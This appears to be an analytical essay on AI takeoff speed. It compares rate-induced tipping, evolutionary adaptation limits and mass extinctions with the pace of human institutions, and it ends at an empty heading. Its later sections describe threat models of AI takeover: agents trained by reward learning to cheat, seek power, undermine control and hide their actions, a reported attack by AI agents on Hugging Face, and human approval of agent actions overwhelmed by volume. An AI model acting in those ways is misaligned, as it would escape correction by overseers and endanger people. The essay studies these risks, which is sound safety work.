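Some level of AI ability may be dangerous to people whatever rules and institutions they have, in which case a slow takeoff would reach the same danger later. But if people could live safely with AI of any level, given the right rules and institutions for that level, their safety depends on whether they can change those rules and institutions in time. The argument that fast change is dangerous is strongest in this second case.

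The standard example of rate-induced tipping is

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + λ)² − 1, with λ = *rt*

Here *x* is the party's position and λ stands for the conditions, which change at the steady rate *r*. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) gives, for any fixed λ, a safe resting point at *x* = −λ − 1 and a point of no return at *x* = −λ + 1. A party below the point of no return drifts back to the safe point, and one above it moves away without limit. As λ grows, both points move down at speed *r* and stay two units apart, so the safe point never disappears.

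To see whether the party can follow, let *y* = *x* + λ, its position relative to the moving conditions. Since λ grows at rate *r*,

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − 1 + *r*

The safe point is now always at *y* = −1. A party that keeps pace has a constant *y*, which requires *y*² = 1 − *r*. If *r* is below 1, this has two solutions. The party settles at the lower one, −√(1 − *r*). The upper one, +√(1 − *r*), is the point of no return for as long as the change continues. At *r* = 1 the two meet at zero. A square can't be negative, so there is no solution when *r* is above 1, and the critical rate is therefore exactly 1.

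| Rate *r* | Lag behind the safe point | Distance left to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | None |

At *r* = 0.9 the party ends up trailing the safe point by a constant 0.68, but at *r* = 1.1 it keeps falling further behind. Starting from the safe point, it reaches *y* = 1 in about eight units of time, and *y* goes to infinity only about one unit later. For five of the first eight units, *y* is between −0.32 and 0.32, where the party falls behind most slowly, so someone watching then could easily conclude that it was coping.

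The critical rate is 1 because the party has a top speed. It moves towards safety at a speed of 1 − *y*², which is never more than 1 and shrinks once the party is more than halfway to the point of no return. The first model has no such limit, so it can be too optimistic, and Ashwin and colleagues show by how much. Close to the safe point, this party has a response time of 0.5, and the point of no return is a distance of 2 away. Dividing the distance by the response time gives a critical rate of 4, four times the true value. By the same reasoning, a government that deals quickly with small disruptions may be much worse at dealing with large ones.

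A party that starts further behind can withstand only slower change. The critical rate is 0.75 for a party that starts at *y* = 0.5 and 0.36 for one that starts at *y* = 0.8.

The party can withstand faster change if the change eventually stops. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, use a version of the model in which λ rises by three units in total, quickly in the middle and slowly at either end. The change can then peak at almost three times the steady critical rate before the party tips. If λ rises by less than two units in total, the party does not tip at any speed. But Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping*, find that the critical rate falls towards the steady one when the change is long and gentle.

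Stopping the change early can also rescue a party that would otherwise be lost. At *r* = 1.1, the party will recover if the change stops within the first eight time units, because it has not yet passed *y* = 1. A pause in AI development could help in the same way if people recognise in time that they are falling behind.

Random shocks make the safe speed lower than the critical rate. At *r* = 0.9 the party has 0.63 units to spare instead of 2, so a shock less than a third as large can tip it. Slyman and Jones find that steady change and random shocks together are much more likely to tip the system than either alone. People living through a takeoff would still face wars, recessions and epidemics, any of which could be disastrous even if they could have survived it at the ordinary pace of change.

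At *r* = 0.9 the party takes about three times as long to recover from a small disturbance as it does when conditions aren't changing, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ritchie and Sieber discuss this as a possible early-warning sign, though such signs can give false alarms.

Tipping need not be permanent. Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish systems that stay in a different state from systems that swing far away and then return, as a nerve cell does after firing. A society that lost control of events for a few years and then regained it would fit the second type. The model therefore supports the conclusion that harm can be lasting in some cases, but it doesn't by itself show that extinction would follow.

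The equation doesn't describe any actual government, and its critical rate of 1 has no meaning outside it. For people, the important question is whether falling behind makes them respond more strongly or less. A regulator that no longer understands the systems it regulates may find it harder to hire experts and to tell which problems are urgent, so it would catch up more slowly the further behind it got, as in the second model. But governments also often ignore a problem until a disaster, then find money and pass laws quickly, which is closer to the first model but helps only if the first disaster is survivable.

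### Speeding up everything except people

Both models require the two sides to change at different speeds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that if every historical process had run faster by the same factor, history would have taken the same course, only sooner. They expect AI to bring "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up a great deal while human thinking, conversation and learning speed up much less. If only technology speeds up, the effect is the same as if everyone who has to deal with it had slowed down.

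They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose technology had changed as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but people had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have had ten years' worth of waking time to deal with a century of inventions. The atomic bomb would have arrived on the same date, but they would have had a tenth of the time to work out what to do about it.

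They also imagine the century's events running at ten times their real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

In the lag model, a slow party eventually makes the right adjustment, and only the delay hurts it. Robert Kennedy, however, thought that haste would have made the decision itself worse. A government can respond sooner by thinking less, but it may then respond wrongly. Kennedy's remark is only one participant's judgement about something that didn't happen, though he was in a good position to judge.

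Some delays come from procedural rules rather than the time people need to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly for this reason. If technology were moving ten times as fast, ten months of ordinary progress would happen in that month. These delays are the easiest to remove, because a legislature can shorten a notice period before an emergency but can't do much about how long a committee needs to read the evidence.

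The thought experiment shows what would follow if technology sped up while people stayed slow, but it assumes that people stay slow, so it isn't evidence that they will. AI may shorten response times by helping people defend themselves and make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help a good deal, but expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to remain a limit. They claim that faster progress would bring problems of its own, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but not that it would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

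### Monthly models and laws that take years

Lawmaking is the usual example of a slow response to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contrasts AI systems that improve from month to month with major legislation that takes years. One of its examples is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to an AI model if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. Developers now get more of their improvements from techniques they apply after the initial training, so the threshold is a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it used to be.

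The evidence behind a law can go out of date quickly. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If this task length triples every year, a law based on two-year-old evidence is designed for agents that could complete tasks only a ninth as long as current agents can.

International rules can take even longer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that multilateral negotiations take years, while AI updates arrive monthly or even weekly. It adds that countries regulate at different times, which can leave gaps in governance. A company that can move its work abroad may choose the country whose rules are furthest behind, so the slowest government's response time can matter more than the average.

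Governments could act earlier, but they would have less evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime. Regular reviews can ease the problem by making early mistakes easier to correct, although they speed up only the revision of a rule and not its first version.

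### Does a slower response prove that people are falling behind?

Comparing monthly AI updates with laws that take years can exaggerate the gap, because the comparison leaves out how much each update changes. Suppose AI improves every month but at the ordinary pace, so that *r* = 1. A government that needs two years to respond takes 24 times as long as one update cycle, but it lags by only two years of progress, well within a margin of five.

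Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this objection formally. They compare the typical time between important changes in deployed AI, τ_AI, with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately, τ_response. The condition

τ_AI < τ_response

says that the next important change arrives before people have dealt with the last one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this doesn't prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, or even that the gap between AI's abilities and people's control of them is widening. The gap widens only if AI's abilities grow faster than control does, with both measured on the same scale.

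In a simple example, each monthly AI release adds one point to what safeguards must handle, and a regulator updates the safeguards every two years. If each update adds 24 points, the gap rises to 24 and falls back to zero in every cycle, so it doesn't widen from one cycle to the next even though the regulator is far slower than the developers. If each update adds only 18 points, the gap peaks at 24 in the first cycle, 30 in the second and 36 in the third. A society with a safety margin of 32 would then be safe for four years and in danger during the next two. One with a margin of 20 would be in danger from the first cycle, whether updates add 24 points or 18.

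Existing safeguards may also cover a new ability before anyone responds to it. An AI agent with read-only access to a database can't alter the records directly, however much its abilities improve, if the restriction holds. It might still do harm by misleading the people who read its output. Developers can also lengthen τ_AI by postponing a release until the safeguards are ready, but this doesn't protect anyone from a model that is already dangerous while its developer uses it internally.

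There can also be danger when the condition is not met. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may control an AI system badly even if its abilities never change, and a shrinking gap may still be too wide.

Their objection doesn't refute the lag model, because *r* measures the amount of change and the model has an explicit safety margin. It does undermine the inference from "AI changes monthly and laws take years" to "people are losing control", which leaves out both quantities. Both are hard to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer a common scale for AI's abilities and people's control, and the five-year margin in the example above is invented. Without these estimates, we can't use the models to determine whether a two-year takeoff would exceed humanity's critical rate.

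For narrower tasks, we can estimate a critical rate. Suppose a person must approve every action an AI agent takes and needs ten minutes to check each one. In an eight-hour day she can check 48. If the agent proposes 40 a day, she keeps up. If it proposes 60, the backlog grows by 12 a day, and after 20 working days she is five days behind. She can make the agent wait or start approving actions without reading them. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a human reviewer provides real control only if she has good enough information, has enough time to judge it, is allowed to step in, and can change what happens.

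She could keep up with more actions if automatic checks and limited permissions made some of them safe to skip. If she could skip half, she could supervise an agent that proposes 96 actions a day. But if the agent became a hundred times as fast and proposed 6,000 a day instead of 60, she could keep up only if more than 99 percent of them were safe to skip.

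## What does slow and fast geological change show?

Whole species can also fail to keep up with change, and fossils show which ones did. The Earth's climate and oceans have changed at very different speeds over the past half billion years, so the fossil record lets us test whether there is a critical rate above which living things can't keep up.

Geology can support two separate arguments about AI takeoff. The first is that sudden change from AI might destroy people who could have adapted to slower change, just as most living things can keep up with drifting continents and slowly shifting climates, but sudden changes have caused mass extinctions. The second is that an AI that thinks far faster than we do might treat people as we treat rock, as a nearly motionless background to use without regard for what we want. Only the first argument is supported by a mathematical theory and fossil evidence.

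### A target that moves

The value of a trait that suits a species best can change with the climate. For a bird, the trait might be its egg-laying date, because its chicks need to hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. As springs get warmer, caterpillars appear earlier, so the best laying date does too. Natural selection then shifts the average laying date in the same direction. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models of this process, called moving-optimum models. If the best value moves at a steady speed, the population's average ends up trailing it by a constant lag.

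Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, give a formula for the fastest change a bird population can survive. We can derive a simpler version in a few lines. Let the best value move by *k* trait units per generation, and let *L* be the lag. The population grows at the rate

growth = *r*<sub>max</sub> − (γ/2)*L*²

where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the growth rate with no lag and γ is the strength of selection, meaning how steeply growth falls away from the best value. Because the lag is squared, doubling it does four times the damage.

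The pull of selection on the average is the slope of this curve, γ*L*. In each generation the average moves by that slope times *G*, the genetic variance, which is the amount of variation in the trait that offspring can inherit. The lag stops growing when the average moves as fast as the best value:

*G*γ*L* = *k*, so *L* = *k* / (*G*γ)

Putting this lag into the growth equation and setting growth to zero gives the critical rate:

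*k*<sub>c</sub> = *G* × √(2γ*r*<sub>max</sub>)

If *G* is 0.5, γ is 0.05 and *r*<sub>max</sub> is 0.1, the square root is 0.1 and the critical rate is 0.05 trait units per generation.

| Speed of change *k* | Lag | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 9.6% |
| 0.025 | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.6 | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 2.4 | −4.4% |

This is the simple lag model from the previous section, with a response time of 1/(*G*γ), or 40 generations, and a safety margin of 2 trait units. Dividing 2 by 40 gives the same 0.05 trait units per generation. Biologists can measure the safety margin because it is the lag at which births no longer make up for deaths.

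A population in trouble can look healthy for a long time. At a speed of 0.06, a population that starts with no lag keeps growing for about 72 generations before it begins to shrink. Kopp and Matuszewski expect extinction to follow quickly, because a smaller population loses genetic variance and so adapts even more slowly.

### What makes a species quick enough

Genetic variance matters most in the formula. Doubling it doubles the critical rate to 0.1, while doubling the maximum growth rate raises the critical rate only to 0.07. Stronger selection also helps, even though badly adapted individuals die sooner, because under weak selection a population can move far from the best value before anything pulls it back. Very strong selection does harm, however, by killing many individuals even when the climate is steady.

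Species that breed slowly are in more danger from rapid change. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, point out that a species with longer generations has to evolve more per generation to keep up with the same yearly change. If two species can each evolve 0.05 units per generation, one that breeds every year can keep up with a change of 0.05 units a year, while one that breeds every 25 years can keep up with only 0.002.

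Some animals can also adjust within their own lifetimes, which biologists call plasticity. For example, a bird may lay earlier in a warm spring. If plasticity covers half of every shift in a trait's best value, evolution has to cover only the other half, so the population can survive change twice as fast, provided that adjusting barely reduces survival or reproduction.

Kopp and Matuszewski's rule of thumb is that few populations can sustain genetic change faster than about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. If a population's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, that is 7 millimetres per generation. Faster change does happen, but often many individuals die. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches grew by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85 percent of the birds died. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests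 low maximum sustainable rates of change* also arrives at low limits and finds that they agree with data from wild populations.

Kopp and Matuszewski describe an attempt to apply the theory to great tits in the Netherlands. One model predicted that even mild climate change would shift the best laying date almost as fast as the birds could sustain. A second model implausibly predicted that faster warming would help them. The researchers blamed the temperature measure they had used as a proxy for the real cause. A critical rate is therefore hard to estimate even for a well-studied bird.

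The formula can overestimate a population's ability to keep up, because in it selection grows stronger the further the population falls behind. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, discuss cases in which selection is too weak when the population is far behind, so the lag grows without limit, much as in rate-induced tipping. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) identifies a separate danger in finite populations that reproduce asexually. Once no individual has the best value of the trait, the whole population becomes less fit than the usual formula predicts and can collapse unexpectedly.

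Accelerating change is even worse. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) models a population whose optimal trait value moves away from its starting point in proportion to time raised to the power α. If α is below 1, the change slows down and the population eventually becomes as well adapted as it would be in an unchanging climate. But the change accelerates if α is above 1, and the harm from lag then grows without limit, however slowly the change began. Exponential AI progress would have the same effect on people who can bear only a fixed amount of lag.

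### Surviving a sudden shock

A population can also shrink after a sudden change and then recover by evolving, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) treats this as a race between adaptation and extinction. The population falls as poorly adapted individuals die out and rises again as better-adapted ones multiply, tracing a U-shaped curve.

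In the example from the table, if the best value moves by six units over 300 generations, or 0.02 units per generation, the population never shrinks. If it moves all six units at once, the population falls to about one 110,000th of its original size before it has adapted enough to grow. A population of ten thousand would die out, while one of ten million would drop to about 90 individuals and might recover.

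As in the earlier models, though, the population survives a small enough change at any speed. A sudden shift of three units cuts it to about 42 percent of its original size before it recovers, and a shift of less than two units never makes it shrink. The population can recover because the best value stops moving after a sudden shift. Under steady change the best value keeps moving, so a population that has fallen too far behind can't catch up.

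Rescue also depends on which gene variants the population carried before the shock. In Orr and Unckless's model, a single variant can save the population. It is more likely to come from existing carriers than from new mutations if its frequency before the shock exceeds the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. With one mutation per million births, that threshold is one carrier in 10,000 if the population shrinks by 1 percent per generation, and one in 100,000 if it shrinks by 10 percent. The threshold falls because a faster decline leaves less time for new mutations to appear. Safeguards against a hard takeoff would probably also have to exist before it began.

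### How sudden was the worst extinction?

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the most severe in the fossil record. Burgess and Bowring (2015), in *High-precision geochronology confirms voluminous magmatism*, put the losses at more than 90 percent of marine species and 75 percent of land species.

In *High-precision timeline for Earth's most severe extinction*, Burgess, Bowring and Shen (2014) measured how long the extinction lasted by dating rocks at Meishan in China. The rocks contain beds of volcanic ash with crystals of zircon, a mineral that traps uranium. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the age of the crystals. From five ash beds, they calculated that the extinction lasted 60,000 years, give or take 48,000.

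This result is about the crisis at sea, and the one on land seems to have gone differently. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites evidence that the crisis lasted about a million years among land vertebrates in the Karoo Basin of southern Africa. *Centennial scale sequences of environmental deterioration preceded the end-Permian mass extinction* finds that in South China the crisis on land began only about 300 years before the one at sea, but at high southern latitudes it began hundreds of thousands of years earlier.

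Even the warming during the marine extinction was slow by the standards of the evolutionary model. The ocean surface warmed by about 10°C in roughly 60,000 years, or 0.00017°C a year. If an animal breeds once a year and each degree of warming moves its best trait value by one unit, that value moves about 300 times more slowly than the critical rate of 0.05. The animal should therefore keep up easily.

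There are several possible reasons the animals died anyway. The warming may have come in bursts too short to show in the rocks, or the total warming may have exceeded anything the animals could evolve to tolerate. Something that came with the warming, such as a loss of oxygen from the water, may also have killed them. Only the first explanation clearly supports the claim that the speed of change kills, so a short extinction by itself is weak evidence for a critical rate.

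### Temperature thresholds

Song, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, studied how temperature change related to marine extinctions between about 450 million and 15 million years ago. They divided this period into 45 intervals of about ten million years each. For each interval, they used the chemistry of fossils and sediments to find the largest change in sea temperature, then divided that change by its duration to get a rate. They compared the size and rate of the change with the rate at which groups of marine animals went extinct, which they calculated from a large fossil database.

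Song and colleagues found that extinction was higher when temperature changes were larger or faster. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, the correlation was 0.63 for size and 0.57 for rate. Without the five largest mass extinctions, these fell to 0.54 and 0.42. The link with rate was clearer for warming, where the correlation was 0.78, than for cooling, where it was weak enough to be due to chance.

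The five largest extinctions all came with temperature changes of at least about 5.2°C, at rates above 10°C per million years. Song and colleagues propose these figures as thresholds for a mass extinction. However, they chose them after seeing the extinction data, and two of the five extinctions had temperature changes of almost exactly 5.2°C, so a sixth large extinction could easily change the temperature threshold. The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming about 55 million years ago, also exceeded the rate threshold without causing a mass extinction.

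### A critical rate for carbon

The geophysicist Daniel Rothman proposes that how to judge whether a change is dangerous depends on how long it lasts. In *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017), he examined 31 disturbances of the ocean's carbon over the past 542 million years. Living things take up the lighter form of carbon more readily than the heavier one, so a change in the ratio of the two in old limestone shows that carbon from living things entered or left the water. Rothman used these ratios to estimate how much carbon each event added.

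For slow changes, he proposes that catastrophe follows when the rate of addition exceeds a critical rate. For changes much shorter than about 10,000 years, which is roughly how long the modern ocean takes to restore its chemistry, only the total amount counts. The two rules meet at the crossover:

critical size = critical rate × crossover time

His critical rate adds about 0.082 percent of the ocean's carbon every thousand years. Over 10,000 years this comes to 0.82 percent, or about 310 billion tonnes in the modern ocean, plus or minus 155 billion.

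This has the same form as the lag model, with the critical size as the safety margin and the crossover time as the response time. It also implies that making a takeoff shorter increases the danger only up to a point, beyond which the size of the change determines the outcome. For example, a government that needs two years to respond will be about equally unprepared for a decade of progress whether it arrives in a week or a month.

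Rothman's results fit his proposal moderately well. The table compares seven of the events he studied, using his estimates of how much carbon each added and how long it took.

| Event | Duration in years | Multiple of the critical rate | Mass extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Permian | 60,000 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Triassic-Jurassic | 50,000 | 2.1 | Yes |
| End-Cretaceous | 26,000 | 1.9 | Yes |
| End-Ordovician | 230,000 | 1.8 | Yes |
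| Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum | 83,000 | 1.8 | No |
| A Miocene warm period | 22,000 | 1.5 | No |
| Frasnian-Famennian | 1,540,000 | 0.3 | Yes |

Eight of the 31 events clearly exceeded the critical rate, and four of those were mass extinctions. Only one of the other 23 was a mass extinction, the Frasnian-Famennian event, and some palaeontologists think that fewer new species were appearing then and that extinctions did not rise. A high rate is therefore a warning sign, but the end-Ordovician and Paleocene-Eocene events had almost the same relative rate and very different results. Rothman suggests that the Paleocene-Eocene carbon may have come from methane, in which case his method gave more than twice the true amount. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* suggests that the damage from a shock may also depend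 on the state of the climate and carbon cycle when it arrives.

It is also unclear how much Rothman's critical rate has to do with adaptation. MIT News presents it as the speed beyond which ecosystems can't adapt, but Rothman calculated it from the rate at which living things normally bury carbon in rock, because an event that adds carbon faster than this must have some unusual source. Exceeding the critical rate shows that the carbon cycle has been badly disrupted, but the rate doesn't measure how fast any animal can evolve.

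### The problem of measuring rates

Measured rates of geological change also depend on the length of the period measured. *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record* (Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling, 2015) collected 194 temperature changes from 93 publications, measured over periods from about a hundred years to more than ten million. When the period was ten times as long, the measured rate was about one-eighth as high.

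Climates don't change steadily. They warm, pause and cool again, so a long-term average hides the periods of fastest change. A train that takes ten hours to cover 500 kilometres averages 50 kilometres an hour, even if it reaches 200 between stations.

Rates of change look lower when averaged over longer periods, which makes comparisons between past and present misleading. The end-Permian warming looks about 42 times slower than the warming of the ocean surface in recent decades, but the first rate is an average over 60,000 years and the second over 50. If we extend the pattern that Kemp and colleagues found to these lengths of time, the difference in length alone would make the older rate look almost 600 times lower. They conclude that the end-Permian warming was probably faster than today's at times, at least for decades.

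If so, the animals may have faced bursts of change far above the average rate, which would help explain why they failed to keep up. The idea that speed killed them could still be right, but it depends on bursts that the rocks are too coarse to show. This limit also means that no one can take a critical rate from the fossil record and apply it to changes lasting years or decades.

Song and colleagues, who include Kemp, acknowledge the problem. They used intervals of similar length for extinctions, but the temperature changes within them lasted from 50,000 years to 6.5 million years. They also found that larger changes tended to be faster, partly because they calculated each rate by dividing the size of the change by its duration. The largest extinctions followed changes that were big and fast, so we can't tell from the data how many species would have survived the same change at a tenth of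 the speed.

### Slow change kills too

Some extinctions followed very slow change. The Southern Ocean cooled by about 10°C over the past ten million years, which is a tenth of the threshold rate that Song and colleagues propose. *Marine plankton show threshold extinction response to Neogene climate change* traces how radiolarians, tiny drifting organisms with skeletons of silica, responded. The first 2°C of cooling had no apparent effect. During the next 4°C, a few species came to dominate the community, and many extinctions followed. In the tropics, where the cooling was only about 3°C, the radiolarians seem to have stayed below their threshold.

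The total size of the change looks more important than its average speed in this cooling, although temperatures also fluctuated. In the simple evolutionary model, such slow cooling would do no harm. The model assumes that a species can always keep evolving in the same direction, but real species reach limits.

Slower change may also prolong an extinction without preventing it. *Tempo of the Late Ordovician mass extinction* finds that this extinction, about 445 million years ago, was the second longest of the five largest mass extinctions, and links its pace to the rate of climate change.

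### Species and people

The geological argument is strongest where the evolutionary model resembles a takeoff, in that conditions keep changing and one party needs time to adapt. It is a much weaker guide to how fast people can adapt, because evolution has no foresight. A species changes only because some individuals leave more offspring than others, so it always responds after conditions have changed. People can see a change coming and pass a law before it arrives or postpone it, all well within one generation.

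Foresight helps only if the forecasts are good. Plasticity is the closest thing to foresight in the biological models, and Kopp and Matuszewski report that strong responses to unreliable signals can make extinction more likely. Similarly, people who prepare for the wrong kind of AI could waste years they needed to prepare for the right one. Forecasts of takeoff differ widely, so preparation may give people less of an advantage over evolution than it first appears.

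Chevin and colleagues list three ways to survive a change in the local environment: evolving, adjusting within a lifetime and moving somewhere else. As the climate warms, a plant's seeds can take root further north, but people may have nowhere to go to escape a technology that the whole world uses.

Geological change also differs from AI takeoff in having no aims. An AI might hide what it is doing until others are defenceless, and the people who develop AI can agree to wait. The fossil record of climate change therefore contains no examples of the worst possibility or of one of the best remedies.

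### People as rock

The other use of geology compares people to the landscape. Critch similarly compares people to plants, which live too slowly for us to deal with them as we deal with one another. Whether rock is a better comparison depends on the speed gap. If a machine thinks ten million times as fast as a person, the largest estimate of the gap, someone walking at one metre a second covers about three metres while the machine does a year's worth of human thinking. Continents move only a few centimetres a year, so she is still much faster than a continent. If the machine is only a hundred times as fast, she appears to move at a centimetre a second, roughly the pace of a fast snail.

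At the highest of these speeds, an AI that consulted people would wait months of its own time for even a short answer. An AI in a hurry would have a reason to act without waiting, particularly if it expected the answer to make little difference.

People mine rock freely because mining it is useful and rock has no wishes, not because rock changes slowly. They closely study slow things that could hurt them. Engineers drill test holes before they build a dam, and cities near volcanoes pay for monitoring. People also protect some slow things that they value, such as thousand-year-old trees. A person who seemed to stand still to a fast AI would still have wishes, and might still be able to switch off its power. The comparison gives a reason to expect a fast AI to be impatient with people, but whether it would treat them as raw material depends on what it wants and what they can do to it.

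## Why would a hard takeoff make human destruction more likely?

A hard takeoff leaves people less time to notice faults, test remedies and negotiate with rivals. For it to end in human destruction, someone or something must also have a reason to act in a way that is disastrous for people, and enough power to succeed. Speed provides neither, so an AI that thought people slow might still leave them alone. A takeoff that lasted a week but produced only better chess programs would endanger nobody.

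The need for these additions is relevant to one objection to the argument from speed. AI Impacts points out that the argument seems to support worry about a wide range of technologies and may not help identify which of them deserve it. Railways and the internet both spread before legislators understood them, and neither came close to ending humanity. The best reply is that a railway can't pursue a goal or overpower an army, while an advanced AI might do both. But this reply relies on AI's goals and power, not its speed. The objection therefore succeeds against speed alone, which only makes people less likely to correct a danger that already exists.

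"Destruction" can also mean several things. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain real influence over the future. Different routes from a hard takeoff lead to different outcomes, and several don't require a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

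| Route | Needs a misaligned AI? | What must be added to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings come too late | Usually | A fault that grows more dangerous as AI improves |
| Safety methods fail on stronger systems | Yes | AI goals that conflict with people's, and the power to win |
| A short lead becomes decisive | No | An owner willing to use it against everyone else |
| Developers deploy AI before safeguards are ready | No | Access to weapons or vital systems |
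| A state strikes first | No | Existing weapons and fear of a rival |

Cunningham and colleagues list five consequences of a self-sustaining acceleration in AI. Workers and firms may face higher adjustment costs. Institutions may fall behind, and political elites could use a brief surge in power to capture them. Progress may be very uneven, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields. Small technical gaps between companies or countries may become large gaps in power. Finally, people would have less time to set up safeguards against misaligned AI. The first three would mostly weaken a society's ability to cope, while the last two lead more directly to a loss of control.

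### Warnings that come too late

Carlsmith's 2021 point about warnings depends on a sequence in which an AI system does some limited harm, and people then investigate, agree on the cause and change how they build or use AI before any system can do irreparable harm. A short takeoff can break this sequence by allowing fewer incidents or leaving too little time to respond to each one.

A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose there is a period of *W* years in which AI can do visible harm but not irreparable harm, and people need one year to act on a warning. Only warnings in the first *W* − 1 years help. If warnings come at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance of getting at least one useful warning is

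1 − e^(−λ(*W* − 1))

The middle column below sets λ at two a year. The right-hand column assumes that faster progress brings incidents closer together, so an average of four occur no matter how short the period is.

| Length of the period | Two warnings a year | Four warnings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | over 99% | 96% |
| 2 years | 86% | 86% |
| 15 months | 39% | 55% |
| 1 year or less | 0 | 0 |

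More frequent warnings help a little at 15 months and not at all at 12. Below 12 months, people are safe only if they can respond in less than a year, for instance because they agreed beforehand what they would do after a certain kind of incident.

There have already been some warnings. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (October 2026) discusses the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano describes the harm from this and similar events as very small in scale, but he thinks the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

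People disagreed about how to respond to the year's hacking incidents. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump did not. So the year in the example has to include time for arguing about what a warning means. Later warnings may be harder to see, because AI models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

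All this assumes that people avoid disaster by deliberately steering events, but AI Impacts notes that such steering may play only a small part in whether civilisations survive. For example, nobody plans the whole food supply of a large city, yet its residents eat. One reply is that unplanned processes have usually kept people alive because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and armies need soldiers. If AI could do the work and the fighting, that protection would disappear.

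This is a good reason to worry about very capable AI at any speed, since a society could lose the protection over fifty years as easily as over one. It doesn't show that people would steer better if they had more time. Robert Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis would have gone worse if it had been shorter. That is some evidence that more time helps, but it concerns a single decision, and the objection remains largely unanswered.

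### Safety methods tested on weaker systems

Developers test a safety method on the AI they have and then rely on it for the AI they build next. Usually the two AIs are similar enough for this to work. In a hard takeoff, the AI that people have to control could be very different from the one that passed the test.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks present training methods give AI a motive to resist control. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, so an agent learns to do whatever brings more reward. It can earn a high score by doing the task well or by fooling whatever does the scoring. Christiano argues that such training could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and that recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility.

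While the systems are weak, people can often catch the cheating. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of an AI's answers to train it. He expects this method to break down at some point. He also expects large parts of AI development to become so hard to follow that people will need AI to check other AI. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he leads, is working on an alternative, but he puts its chance of success nearer 10 percent than 50.

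He estimates that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the world has seen in the nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. Nine years of progress in six months is 18 times the ordinary pace. Suppose a developer needs three months to test a safety method, and the method will fail on systems five years ahead of today's. At the ordinary pace, the developer could test it at 20 successive stages and would probably see it weaken. At the faster pace, five years of progress takes a little over three months, so the developer has time for only one test.

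Automated researchers could also work on safety, perhaps just as fast. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can tell good safety work from bad. A computer can check a formal proof, so people could rely on an AI's proofs without trusting its motives. But people would still have to check work on making a system's goals safe, because no computer can yet tell whether those goals are safe, and an AI aiming for high scores has a reason to produce work that only looks right.

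An AI that wants reward won't necessarily try to take over, though. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists several ways this could end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in gaining more control, or it might decide that a takeover is too risky. People might also notice the problem while they can still fix it. Misalignment leads to catastrophe only if none of these happens, and a fast takeoff mainly reduces the chance that people notice in time.

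### When a lead of months becomes decisive

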